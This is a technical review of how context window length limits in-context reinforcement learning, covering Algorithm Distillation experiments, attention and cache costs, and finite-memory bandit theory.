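# Context window length as a limit on in-context reinforcement learning

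## How an agent learns inside its context, and what fits there

An agent doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a task through trial, error and reward without any change to its neural network's weights. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns by adjusting its network's weights as experience comes in. For an in-context learner, all the weight updates happen earlier, during outer training over many tasks. When the agent then meets a new task, only its record of observations, actions and rewards changes from one attempt to the next.

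An in-context reinforcement learning agent performs better as information about the task builds up in its input. If what the agent learns is held in that input, limits on the input may also limit the learning, and in most of these agents the input has a maximum length. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace such agents back to work from 2016 and credit the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind.

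### A dark room with a key and a door

Laskin and colleagues tested their method on tasks including Dark Key-to-Door, in which an agent moves around a room of 9 by 9 cells. At each timestep it receives its coordinates and can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stay put. A key and a door each occupy one cell, and both are invisible. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 50 timesteps. The agent then starts again from a random cell, while the key and door stay where they were. In each episode, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the key and another 1 for reaching the door with the key. Everything else earns 0, so the most it can earn in an episode is 2. The key and door can each be in any of the 81 cells, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks.

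A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions, a function from what it observes to a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the textbook case, a policy needs to read only the current state because that state contains everything that matters, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Dark Key-to-Door is partially observable, meaning that the current observation leaves out part of the true situation. An agent at coordinates (4, 7) receives the same observation in all 6,561 tasks, whether or not it has picked up the key.

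A fixed policy that reads only coordinates therefore behaves the same way in every task. It may sometimes find the key by chance, but on average it does no better in the thousandth episode than in the first. Memory within a single episode helps a little because the agent can avoid cells it has already tried. But in 50 moves it can reach at most 51 of the 81 cells, counting the starting one, and it must find two things in the right order.

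If the agent keeps the record of earlier episodes, it can explore and learn by trial and error without any change to its weights. No two cells in the room are more than 16 moves apart, so once the record shows where the key and door are, the agent can always collect the key and reach the door within 32 moves. A careful agent needs a handful of episodes to find both. It searches until a reward marks the key, then goes straight to the key in the next episode and spends the remaining 34 or more moves looking for the door.

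A lifetime is all the episodes an agent plays on one task without a memory reset. (Some papers call an episode a "trial", and some call the whole lifetime an "episode".) Beck and colleagues treat the lifetime as one long partially observable problem in which the hidden part is the task's identity, so the best policy has to depend on the history, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant. Agents built on language models fit the same description. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines their policy as a map from the transcript of all earlier episodes, plus the current unfinished one, to the next action.

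### What attention costs

Most of these agents use a transformer, a network built on an operation called attention. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, vectors that each stand for one item, such as a coordinate pair, an action or a reward. For every token the network computes three more vectors: a query, a key (unrelated to the key in the room) and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the number of entries in each query and key. The action at timestep 180 can therefore depend directly on a reward from timestep 23.

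The context window is the stretch of past timesteps that the transformer can attend to directly when it chooses an action. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) traces the window's fixed limit to the original transformer design and the computation that attention requires.

During training, the network processes a whole sequence at once and computes an attention score between each of its n tokens and every earlier token. That makes about n²/2 scores, so doubling the sequence length quadruples the attention computation. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to n, so attention accounts for little of the total in short sequences and most of it in long ones. Laskin and colleagues say they trained on excerpts spanning several episodes, rather than complete records of learning, because of this quadratic growth.

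The agent runs one step at a time, and recomputing every earlier key and value at each step would be wasteful, so implementations store them in a key-value cache. *KV Admission* (2025) describes how the system computes one new pair per token, appends it to the cache, and attends over everything accumulated so far. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) gives the cache size as sequences running in parallel × layers × tokens × attention heads × the combined length of a key and a value × bytes per number. Only the token count grows during an agent's lifetime, so the cache grows linearly. The network of Laskin and colleagues had 4 layers and 4 heads sharing an embedding of 64 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, and with the usual even split between heads, its cache takes 2,048 bytes per token. That is small, but the same formula applies to large language models, which typically spend more time reading the cache than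 calculating once they pass a few thousand tokens.

Under full-history attention, the agent attends to every past timestep of its lifetime, so its deployment state (everything it stores about its history while it runs) keeps growing. A sliding window is commonly used to keep the state at a fixed size. Once the window is full, each new timestep replaces the oldest one. *ICR-RL* (2025) notes that the discarded episodes may have contained something the agent still needs. However, cached values computed while an old timestep was still in the window can retain information about it after it is dropped. The effective memory length, the number of past timesteps with any influence on an action, may therefore exceed the window.

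### Counting what fits

N episodes of H timesteps, at k tokens per timestep, take up N × H × k tokens, so a context window of W tokens holds W / (H × k) episodes.

In Dark Key-to-Door, H is 50. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses one token each for the observation, action and reward, so k is 3 and four episodes need 4 × 50 × 3 = 600 tokens. The Algorithm Distillation agent trained on this task for comparison had a window of 300 tokens, which holds 100 timesteps, or two episodes. But the designer chooses k, and Moeini and colleagues list several methods, including the original Algorithm Distillation, that stack the action, reward and observation into a single token. Four episodes then need only 200 tokens. Timesteps and episodes are therefore better than token counts for comparing how much experience agents from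 different papers can hold.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) cuts each Atari screen into 36 patches and adds one token each for target return, action and reward, which makes k = 39 tokens per timestep. Its window covered four timesteps, or 156 tokens, a small fraction of one episode. An episode's length depends on the game, the player and any cap researchers set. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports caps of 5 and 30 minutes of play. At 60 frames a second, with the agent acting on every fourth frame, these caps equal 4,500 and 27,000 timesteps. *ANO* (2026) also sets a cap of 27,000 timesteps for Atlantis, a game that a good player can otherwise keep going indefinitely.

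| Four episodes of | Timesteps per episode | Tokens per timestep | Tokens needed | Cache at 2,048 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Key-to-Door | 50 | 3 | 600 | 1.2 MB |
| Atari, 5-minute cap | 4,500 | 39 | 702,000 | 1.4 GB |
| Atari, 30-minute cap | 27,000 | 39 | 4,212,000 | 8.6 GB |

Computation is a bigger problem than storage here, because training on 702,000 tokens instead of 600 requires about 1.4 million times as many attention scores. Using one token per timestep would shorten the 30-minute case to 108,000 tokens, which is still 180 times the Dark Key-to-Door figure. Laskin and colleagues chose tasks with episodes short enough for several to fit into an ordinary transformer's context, and they left out Atari partly because its episodes are too long.

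### Two ways to train such an agent

One way to train an agent that learns in context is Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer learns to imitate an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm. Researchers run the source algorithm separately on many tasks. The observations, actions and rewards from each run, from the first episode to the last, form a learning history. The transformer then learns to predict the source algorithm's next action from the preceding stretch of history; the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action actually taken. Behaviour improves over the course of a history, so the transformer can predict well only if it infers from earlier episodes how well the source algorithm currently performs and how it would improve next. Trained on 2,000 learning histories, the agent of Laskin and colleagues came close to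 the best possible score on Dark Key-to-Door tasks that were mostly new to it. Context length already matters during training, because a stretch of history shorter than an episode contains almost no learning for the transformer to imitate.

The other route applies reinforcement learning to whole lifetimes, without supplying examples of learning. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent in a simulated 3D world on lifetimes of one to six episodes, each 75 to 300 timesteps long. The agent's memory carried over between episodes and was reset only at the end of the lifetime. Beck and colleagues write the objective as the expected return summed over the episodes of a lifetime, sometimes leaving out the first few as free exploration. Spending an early episode finding out how the world works is therefore worthwhile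 if the gain in later episodes outweighs the reward lost in that one. The Adaptive Agent learned to adapt to new tasks about as quickly as human players. Its longest training lifetime had six episodes of 300 timesteps, or 1,800 in all.

### Does improvement stop where the window ends?

However it was trained, an agent with fixed weights can learn about a new task only through what it stores. This suggests that the agent stops improving once its experience no longer fits in the context window. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this claim, arguing that methods that keep entire episodes in context work only in environments with short episodes. Ma and colleagues likewise identify the sliding window as the bottleneck of Algorithm Distillation because it truncates the agent's view of its own past.

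A sliding window drops old episodes, but the episodes that replace them may be better. In Dark Key-to-Door with a window of two episodes, once the agent reaches both key and door every time, each new episode records both locations again, so losing older episodes does no harm. But the only record that a cell is empty is the agent's visit to it, and once that visit leaves the window, the agent may search the cell again. A short window should therefore hurt most where a search takes longer than the window covers, and much less where every success renews the record. The agent also needs to retain very little information. Identifying one task among 6,561 takes about 13 bits, while the raw history takes up hundreds of tokens.

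Suppose, then, that an agent's rewards rise for some episodes and go flat. The window is only one of four suspects.

A failure is due to storage when the information the agent needs has dropped out of its context window. Ma and colleagues isolated this failure with a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The agent made 50 choices, went through 50 meaningless timesteps with zero reward, and then made 50 more choices among the same options. An Algorithm Distillation agent with a window of 50 timesteps had lost the results of its first 50 choices by the time the second set began, so it had to explore again. An agent with a window of 300 timesteps still had those results and used them.

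An agent can perform poorly when its lifetime exceeds the training horizon, the longest lifetime it saw during outer training, even if its context window still has room. In the same bandit task, outer training used a gap of 50 timesteps. When Ma and colleagues increased the gap to 100 and 200, the long-window agent did substantially worse, although the full histories (200 and 300 timesteps) still fit in its window.

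Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that search for a hidden goal while limiting their contact with hazards. In a grid room, they compared agents trained on sequences of about 10 and about 50 episodes, then tested both with a 1,000-timestep window. The agent trained on shorter sequences had a higher return in episode 10 (0.834 against 0.751) but a much lower one in episode 50 (0.532 against 0.980). Two simulated robots, Point and Car, trained on sequences of 1,500 timesteps, about 20 episodes, then ran for 100 episodes with the window still at 1,500 timesteps. Car's return fell from 0.911 in episode 20 to 0.039 in episode 50, and Point's fell from 0.642 to 0.339 by episode 100. Lack of room is unlikely to explain these falls, because the window held about as many episodes late in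 the run as it had when the robots were doing well. But the later episodes came from the middle of a long lifetime, and outer training had probably included little or nothing of that kind.

The quality of what the agent imitated or trained on also limits how well it can perform. Ma and colleagues show that a perfect imitator in effect infers which task it is likely to be in and then acts as the source algorithm would act there. If the source algorithm never masters the task, a longer window won't supply the missing skill. Their own source algorithm was far from optimal on Dark Key-to-Door, and they say this held their agents back. Two rival methods scored higher, but one needed optimal actions and the other desired returns, which most tasks don't provide. Task selection matters in a similar way for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The Adaptive Agents Team filtered its training tasks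 because most random ones were likely to be too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from them.

Performance can also plateau even when the window is made much longer. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that have to work with unfamiliar partners, using windows from 500 to 10,000 timesteps. On one of the hardest layouts, Algorithm Distillation scored −7.9 with 500 timesteps, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000, and still longer windows did not reverse the poor result. This is evidence against storage as the limit, but it does not show which of the other possible causes is responsible.

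Finally, limited compute can make a long window look worse than a short one. In the bandit with a gap of 50, Ma and colleagues tracked regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, during outer training. Both agents started at about 33. The short-window agent improved faster but then plateaued. The long-window agent was still behind after 20,000 weight updates, overtook it at around 25,000 to 30,000, and ended at 6.9. Stopping at 20,000 updates would have made the longer window look harmful. The long-window agent also used 263 million arithmetic operations per action, compared with 60 million for the short-window agent, so a comparison at equal compute instead of equal updates would have favoured the short window for even longer.

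## Theory: what can be learned from a limited history

When an agent stops improving in an experiment, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a full context window or poor training. In theory, we can separate the two by assuming perfect outer training and asking how well any agent could do using only the last W timesteps. We call such an agent a windowed learner. Its action is a function, possibly randomised, of only the last W observations, actions and rewards. W is therefore the effective memory length, which in a transformer can exceed the context window.

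### What a window costs in a bandit

The loss from a limited context is easiest to calculate in a bandit, where the agent repeatedly pulls one of K arms with unknown average rewards. Suppose one arm is the best and every other arm's average reward is Δ lower. Rewards are noisy, so judging an arm takes several samples, and a cautious agent might want at least n samples of every arm in its window of W steps at all times. Every stretch of W steps then contains at least n pulls of each of the K − 1 worse arms. Over a long lifetime, worse arms therefore take up at least a fraction (K − 1)n/W of all pulls, and the agent loses at least Δ(K − 1)n/W per step on average.

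With K = 10, n = 10 and W = 1,000, that is 90 pulls in every 1,000, or 9%. If Δ is 0.2, the agent loses 0.018 reward per step for as long as it runs, which comes to 18 over 1,000 steps and 18,000 over a million. A window of 10,000 steps would cut this rate to a tenth, but the total loss would still grow in proportion to time.

After ten samples, an arm that is truly 0.2 worse than the best arm will still look better about 2% of the time if the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Coin-flip rewards have a standard deviation near 0.5, so the same reliability requires 28 samples per arm and puts 25% of all pulls on worse arms. Smaller gaps also require more samples, because n grows with the inverse square of Δ. Halving the gap to 0.1 raises n from 10 to 40, puts 36% of pulls on worse arms and doubles the loss to 0.036 per step.

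An agent that keeps its full history never has to repeat a test just because it has lost the results. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (Geiger, Eloy and Wyart, 2021) cites the standard result for two arms, which is that over m pulls, the best strategy spends a share of order ln(m)/m on the worse arm. The number of wasted pulls then grows only as ln(m), which doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. If such an agent had wasted 90 pulls by step 1,000 and continued on a logarithmic curve, it would have wasted about 180 by step 1,000,000, compared with 90,000 for the windowed learner.

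### Information carried by behaviour

The formula (K − 1)n/W measures what a learner gives up by keeping fresh samples of every option. It is not a lower bound for every windowed learner, because an agent also sees its own past actions and can use them to retain a conclusion after the evidence for it has left the window.

With the same ten arms and the same window of 1,000 steps, suppose the agent pulls the arms in rotation until the window is full, which gives it 100 samples of each. It then pulls the arm with the highest average. From then on, whenever the latest pull broke the rotation, the agent repeats that pull. (If the winner happens to be next in the rotation, pulling it doesn't break the rotation, so the agent compares the arms once more, on almost identical data, before the rotation breaks.) A thousand steps later, every sample of the other nine arms has left the window, which now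 holds a thousand pulls of one arm. Since the agent only ever repeats an arm after a comparison, that pattern is a record of the result.

The rotating agent makes 900 pulls of worse arms, a one-time loss of 180 reward. The agent that keeps refreshing its samples loses the same amount by step 10,000 and continues to lose 0.018 reward per step. With a noise level of 0.3, the rotating agent has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of settling permanently on a wrong arm. Its expected loss therefore also keeps growing, but only by about two millionths of a reward per step.

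Geiger and colleagues took the idea much further. In their problem, one of two arms, A and B, gives a reward of +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and the other gives +1 with probability (1 − μ)/2 and −1 otherwise. The agent doesn't know which is which and sees only its last m actions and rewards. It nearly always repeats the action it took m steps ago, so its recent actions form a repeating pattern of As and Bs. For m = 7, there are 20 such patterns, counting rotations as the same. They form a chain from all As to all Bs in which neighbours differ by a single letter, and the agent's place on the chain serves as its memory. The agent moves one place towards all As only if every A in its window returned +1 and every B returned −1, and towards all Bs only in the opposite case. Even then, it moves only with a small probability.

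Each move therefore requires seven unanimous results, and the two ends are 19 moves apart. With μ = 0.1, the arms succeed 55% and 45% of the time, and Geiger and colleagues' formula gives a long-run error rate of about 3 wrong pulls in a trillion. An agent that pulled seven times and then had to guess would be wrong 39% of the time. In general, the long-run error shrinks roughly as α raised to the power 2^m, where α = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ).

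This result shows that, in principle, a short window does not by itself force an agent to keep giving up reward to relearn old information, but the conditions are restrictive. It holds for two arms and two hypotheses, in the limit of extremely long lifetimes, since the agent must wait for many rare runs of results. The chain of patterns also rests on a conjecture in combinatorics, which mathematicians have checked for prime m up to 37.

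Outside bandits, the favourable case is a goal the agent keeps returning to, like the key and door in Dark Key-to-Door. Returning to the goal both earns reward and preserves the information, so the agent needs no special code as long as the gap between successive visits is shorter than W.

A cue that appears only once is much harder to retain with a short context window. Suppose a light in the first episode is red or green, and its colour determines which of two doors gives a reward in the tenth. The agent's reward-seeking actions in between don't depend on the colour, so they don't preserve it. The agent could deliberately record the colour in its actions, say by keeping to the left wall after red and the right wall after green. This requires spare actions that barely reduce reward, and outer training that rewards the habit. Algorithm Distillation is unlikely to provide such training, because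 the source algorithm typically stores what it has learned in its weights and so has no such habit for the transformer to copy. This is why a short stretch of empty timesteps was enough to make the short-window agent of Ma and colleagues explore its bandit a second time.

Evidence about options that the agent no longer tries disappears in the same way. After a thousand pulls of arm 7, nothing in the window shows whether arm 3 was a close second or much worse. If arm 7 stops giving rewards, the windowed learner has to sample all nine alternatives again, while an agent with its full history could go straight to arm 3 if that arm had been a close second. In general, an agent's recent actions show which option it settled on, but not the evidence for that choice or which options it ruled out.

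### Classical results on finite memory

Statisticians studied this problem decades before transformers existed. Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, credit Robbins with introducing it in 1956. In his version, the agent chooses between two coins and tries to get as many heads as possible. It is a windowed learner with W = k, so it can use only the results of its last k tosses. Its rule also cannot depend on time, so the same k results must lead to the same choice at toss 50 and at toss 5,000,000.

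A simple rule of this kind is to keep tossing the same coin until it gives k tails in a row, and then switch. A coin that gives tails with probability q lasts (q^−k − 1)/(1 − q) tosses on average before the switch. Suppose the coins give heads 70% and 50% of the time. With k = 5, the agent tosses the better coin 586 times on average before switching and the worse one 62 times, so it uses the better coin 90% of the time. With k = 10, the averages are about 242,000 and 2,046 tosses, and the share rises to 99.2%. The agent never compares the two coins, but it tends to keep the better one longer, so its still using a coin is evidence in that coin's favour. Smith and Pyke found rules uniformly better than those of Robbins and of Isbell, who had taken up the problem in 1959, and conjectured that one member of a larger class was the best of all. Cover and Hellman (1970) reported in *The Two-Armed-Bandit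 Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* that the question was still open five years later.

Cover and Hellman report that Cover showed in 1968 that k = 2 is enough if the rule may depend on time. A rule can read only the last two tosses and the toss number, and still have its share of tosses with the better coin tend to 1, whatever the two biases are. This works because the same two results can mean different things at different times, for example during a scheduled test and after it. But keeping track of time also takes memory, and counting to a million takes 20 bits. An agent whose input includes the current timestep does not have to store those bits itself.

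Cover and Hellman then solved the version without a clock for a more general memory. Their agent has m memory states and may update them in any way it likes, with random choices allowed, as long as the rule stays the same over time. Let l be the largest factor by which a single result can favour one hypothesis over the other. When both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, no such agent can use the better arm for a long-run share of more than

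l^(m−1) / (l^(m−1) + 1),

and agents exist that come as close to this as one likes. The limit arises because one result can shift the odds by no more than l, so m states can span only a limited range of confidence. In the near-optimal design the states form a line. Strong evidence for one arm moves the agent one way and strong evidence for the other moves it back, and it leaves the two end states only with a very small probability. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the construction to earlier work on testing hypotheses with finite memory.

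For coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.8, tails is twice as likely from the second as from the first, so l = 2. Ten states then allow a share of up to 512/513, or 99.8%. For biases of 0.5 and 0.501, l is only about 1.002, and 500 states allow no more than 73%. But 500 states take only 9 bits to store, and 12 bits are enough for the roughly 2,300 states that would allow 99%.

A window of k coin tosses can take at most 4^k different values, so the theorem covers Robbins's problem too. Any rule that does not take time into account falls short of 1 by some fixed amount, and its total loss grows in proportion to time, unless single results can be arbitrarily conclusive, so that l has no upper limit. A good rule can make the rate of growth exponentially small, whereas refreshing every arm only makes it proportional to 1/W.

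Some algorithms deliberately resample arms as old data leaves the window. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms with fewer samples, and pull the arm with the highest total. Garivier and Moulines's sliding-window UCB computes the average and the bonus from only the last W pulls. As an arm's samples leave the window, its bonus grows until the agent pulls it again, so the agent pulls each worse arm on the order of ln(W)/Δ² times per window. The rule depends on time only until the window first fills, and on a bandit that never changes, its regret grows linearly, as derived above. But Garivier and Moulines designed it for payoffs that change, where old samples mislead and an agent that had settled on one arm would miss the change.

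### What the guarantees for in-context learners assume

The classical theorems concern the best possible rule. A separate body of work covers which rules a transformer learns or can represent, under quite different assumptions about how much of the history is available.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In outer training, the model receives recorded interactions from a task, plus one state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. When deployed on a new task, it starts with an empty record, samples actions from its own predictions, and adds each finished episode to the record. While the record is short, several tasks remain plausible and the predictions are spread over the best actions for each, so sampling from them leads the model to explore.

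Lee and colleagues proved that this amounts to posterior sampling, a well-studied method in which the agent draws one task at random from those still plausible, weighted by their probability, and acts for one episode as if that task were the true one. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over K episodes is at most of order H^(3/2) · S · √(AK), up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that no task is more than a constant factor more likely in testing than in training. For tasks longer than one step, the network must also see the current episode's states and actions in a form that the experiments left out. The proof also assumes that the context window holds the whole history, which before episode K + 1 includes all K earlier episodes.

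The theorem also requires that the actions in the training records depend on no knowledge of the task beyond the results visible in the record. A network trained this way learns not to treat the choice of actions as evidence about the task. This is correct when the record is complete, but a sliding window drops earlier results that influenced the actions still in view. Those actions therefore provide evidence about the task that the network would ignore.

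For example, Lee and colleagues used bandits with five arms, whose average payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose a window contains only pulls of an arm that pays 0.8 on average. Under the prior, the chance that at least one of the four unseen arms is better is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Posterior sampling would therefore try another arm 59% of the time, however thoroughly the agent had tested the others before. A windowed posterior sampler thus keeps exploring and cannot rely on its behaviour to preserve what it learned. This problem did not arise in the experiments because they stopped at 500 pulls, the size of the largest records in training.

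Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) also cover Algorithm Distillation in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. They show that a transformer trained by imitation earns nearly the same reward as its source algorithm, given enough training data and a network able to represent the algorithm. For bandits whose payoffs are linear in known features of each arm, they construct one such network that imitates LinUCB, which estimates the payoffs by regression and adds a UCB bonus, and another that imitates Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling. A third network imitates UCB-VI, a method comparable to LinUCB for tasks with many states.

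All three networks take the complete history as input, for a lifetime of fixed length T, so these guarantees also assume that the whole history fits in the window. For the two linear-bandit algorithms, the number of layers grows roughly as √T, because the layers carry out the successive steps of the regression. The difference in reward between the imitator and its source grows at most as T² divided by the square root of the number of training histories, with a further factor for the size of the network. For LinUCB, keeping that difference below √T takes a number of histories that grows roughly as T^6.5, so doubling the lifetime means about 90 times as much data. That much data is guaranteed to be enough, but actual training may need far less. A longer lifetime can still require a larger network and more training data, even when the window has room for all of it.

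Two constructions from 2026 drop the assumption. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of simplified attention, without the softmax, can carry out SARSA, a classic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state as a weighted sum of features and corrects the weights whenever the next step doesn't match the estimate. The input holds a short stretch of recent experience and the current list of weights. The output is a corrected list, which goes into the next input along with new experience, while the network's own parameters stay fixed.

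In their experiments, the window was 20 steps long and the carried list had 36 numbers, or 144 bytes at 4 bytes each. On 100 unseen tasks with nine states and four actions, the transformer closely tracked SARSA and approached the best possible return over many updates. It kept improving far past the window, even though it could see only the last 20 steps. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) extended the approach to Q-learning, which can improve on the behaviour that produced its data. It used two layers and the same short window plus carried list.

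These constructions avoid the window limit by adding a recurrent memory, a list of value estimates that preserves less than a full history would. The list doesn't record how often the agent has tried each action, so the agent has no basis for a UCB bonus. Liang and Lai had their SARSA agents explore by choosing a random action one time in ten, which uses up a fixed share of steps for as long as it continues. Their theorems accordingly guarantee correct updates but not low regret. The theorems guarantee that training converges only when it starts near the solution, and the training used SARSA's own updates as examples. A single-head version with ordinary softmax attention fell short.

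If nothing carries over from one window to the next, context length sets a hard limit on accuracy. Two other papers prove results of this type for a simpler problem, estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that generates a series of intermediate estimates from the same n steps of experience. The squared error falls geometrically with each extra estimate until it reaches a floor that shrinks roughly as 1/n. More computation can't lower this floor, but doubling the experience in context roughly halves it. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that softmax attention converges as the number of layers grows, assuming the experience in context visits every state, so the theorem doesn't cover windows too short for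 that.

### How many bits a task requires

A carried list of numbers is also limited, because a deployment state of B bits can take at most 2^B values. Two histories that leave the agent in the same state lead to the same behaviour from then on, so the agent can distinguish at most 2^B histories, however long it runs. Cover and Hellman similarly write that an m-valued statistic "can only 'count to m'".

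In a bandit with ten arms and coin-flip rewards, each pull has 20 possible outcomes, so after 93 pulls there are more possible histories than 400 bits can distinguish. But most of the differences between them don't matter. An agent can run an ordinary UCB rule, which has logarithmic regret, using only the number of pulls and wins for each arm. Over a lifetime of a million pulls, those totals fit in 20 counters of 20 bits each, or 400 bits. A window of the last 1,000 pulls takes more than 4,300 bits, yet it can leave the agent with regret that grows in proportion to time, because it stores recent details instead of lifetime totals. Cover and Hellman's limit applies to the counters only once they are full, and each doubling of the lifetime adds just one bit per counter.

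Common test tasks require even less. In Dark Key-to-Door, the locations of the key and door take 13 bits. While the agent is still searching, it also has to know where it has already looked, which takes two bits per cell, one for "no key here" and one for "no door here". With one more bit for whether the agent is holding the key, the total is under 200 bits, or 25 bytes, about an eightieth of what the small transformer of Laskin and colleagues caches for a single token. Lee and colleagues tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in a dark room with 100 possible goals, where identifying the goal takes 7 bits, and in a 3D room with four coloured boxes, where identifying the right box takes 2. In the random tasks of Liang and Lai, a full description of the dynamics and rewards takes 324 numbers, but specifying the best action in each of nine states takes only 18 bits.

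Capacity is therefore a real limit, but these tasks need little of it. It would matter in a task where many unrelated facts all affect later decisions, since N independent yes-or-no facts take N bits. Even then, the number of facts would have to be large. Storing the key locations for a building of 1,000 rooms, each with its own key in one of 81 cells, takes about 6,300 bits, or 800 bytes.

The count is an upper limit on what a state can hold, and a trained network may use only a small part of it. Geiger and colleagues saw a sign of this in their two-armed problem when they compared the agent that sees its last m actions and rewards with one that can rewrite its memory freely, giving both the same number of memory states. The agent with free memory can do everything the window agent can, but after training from random policies, it chose the worse arm more often.

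## Experiments on context size in Algorithm Distillation

Algorithm Distillation is a practical test of these limits. Laskin and colleagues trained versions of their agent with different context sizes and let them play for far longer than the context could cover.

### From recorded learning to a learner

Each learning history for Algorithm Distillation runs until the source algorithm's policy converges. The source algorithm for Dark Key-to-Door and Dark Room was A3C, which updates one policy using many copies of the agent playing in parallel. Dark Room is the simpler of the two environments, with a single hidden goal and 20-timestep episodes. For Watermaze, a 3D pool where the agent uses camera images to look for a hidden platform, Laskin and colleagues recorded 4,000 histories from a version of DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action.

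Each training excerpt starts at a random point in a history and covers c consecutive timesteps, where c is the context size. Written out for a transformer with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾).

Here n indexes the histories, aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ and oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ are the source algorithm's action and observation at timestep t, and hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ is everything before timestep t. In practice, h includes only what came earlier in the excerpt. A timestep adds 1.39 to the loss if the transformer gave the source's action a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if it gave a probability of 0.9. The excerpts aren't labelled with their position in the history, so the behaviour is the only evidence of how far the source algorithm had progressed.

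On a new task, the agent starts with an empty context and fills it with its own experience, keeping a sliding window of the last c timesteps. The value of c sets both the length of the training excerpts and how much history the agent can attend to during the task.

### Why expert data is not enough

A context that spans several episodes does not produce learning by itself. For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer with the same context size on expert episodes only, a method they call Expert Distillation. The transformer's performance stayed flat or got worse in Dark Room, a larger and harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze.

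An expert goes straight to the goal, so its episodes contain no examples of searching. On a new task the agent has to search first, which puts it in situations that never came up in training. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a second problem. Every expert episode ends in success, so the transformer cannot learn to respond differently when a reward does not appear. The post speculates that the agent picks a goal position familiar from training and keeps returning to it. Dark Key-to-Door was a partial exception, where the agent improved slightly. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the random starting cells, which sometimes put the agent beside the key.

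*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* also reports a Dark Room test in which the context was filled in advance with episodes from a source agent at various stages of training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The Expert Distillation agent improved slightly and then stayed about as good as the policy in its context. The Algorithm Distillation agent kept improving until it was close to optimal, and it reached that level faster when the initial episodes were better.

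The number of training tasks also matters. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no learning on new tasks over 300 episodes. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 performed best. A flat learning curve can therefore result from too few training tasks, even if the context is long enough.

### How long the context has to be

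Laskin and colleagues trained several versions of the agent that differed only in context size, c, to find how much context it needed. Learning first appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. Their discussion of this test names Dark Room as the environment, but the plot's caption names Dark Key-to-Door. Two to four episodes would be 40 to 80 timesteps in Dark Room and 100 to 200 in Dark Key-to-Door. The longer figures fit better with their plots of which past tokens the transformer attends to, which show a 200-timestep context and 50-timestep episodes.

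How long a reward stays in context helps explain the result. With a context of exactly one episode, a reward from timestep 5 of the last episode drops out after timestep 5 of the current one. In Dark Room this may be enough, because the agent always starts from the centre and can get back to the goal as quickly as before. In Dark Key-to-Door the agent starts from a random cell. If it found the key at timestep 5 last time, it may start 16 moves away from the key and lose the record before it arrives. A context of two episodes solves this problem because the whole previous episode stays in context until the current one ends. A third or fourth episode gives some protection against an unlucky episode in which the agent finds nothing.

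But the short contexts could have failed for two reasons, and the test cannot separate them. An agent with a context of half an episode forgets the goal between episodes, and it has also trained on excerpts that contain almost no improvement to imitate. Separating the two effects would require a mismatch between training and deployment, such as training on long excerpts and then shortening the window at deployment.

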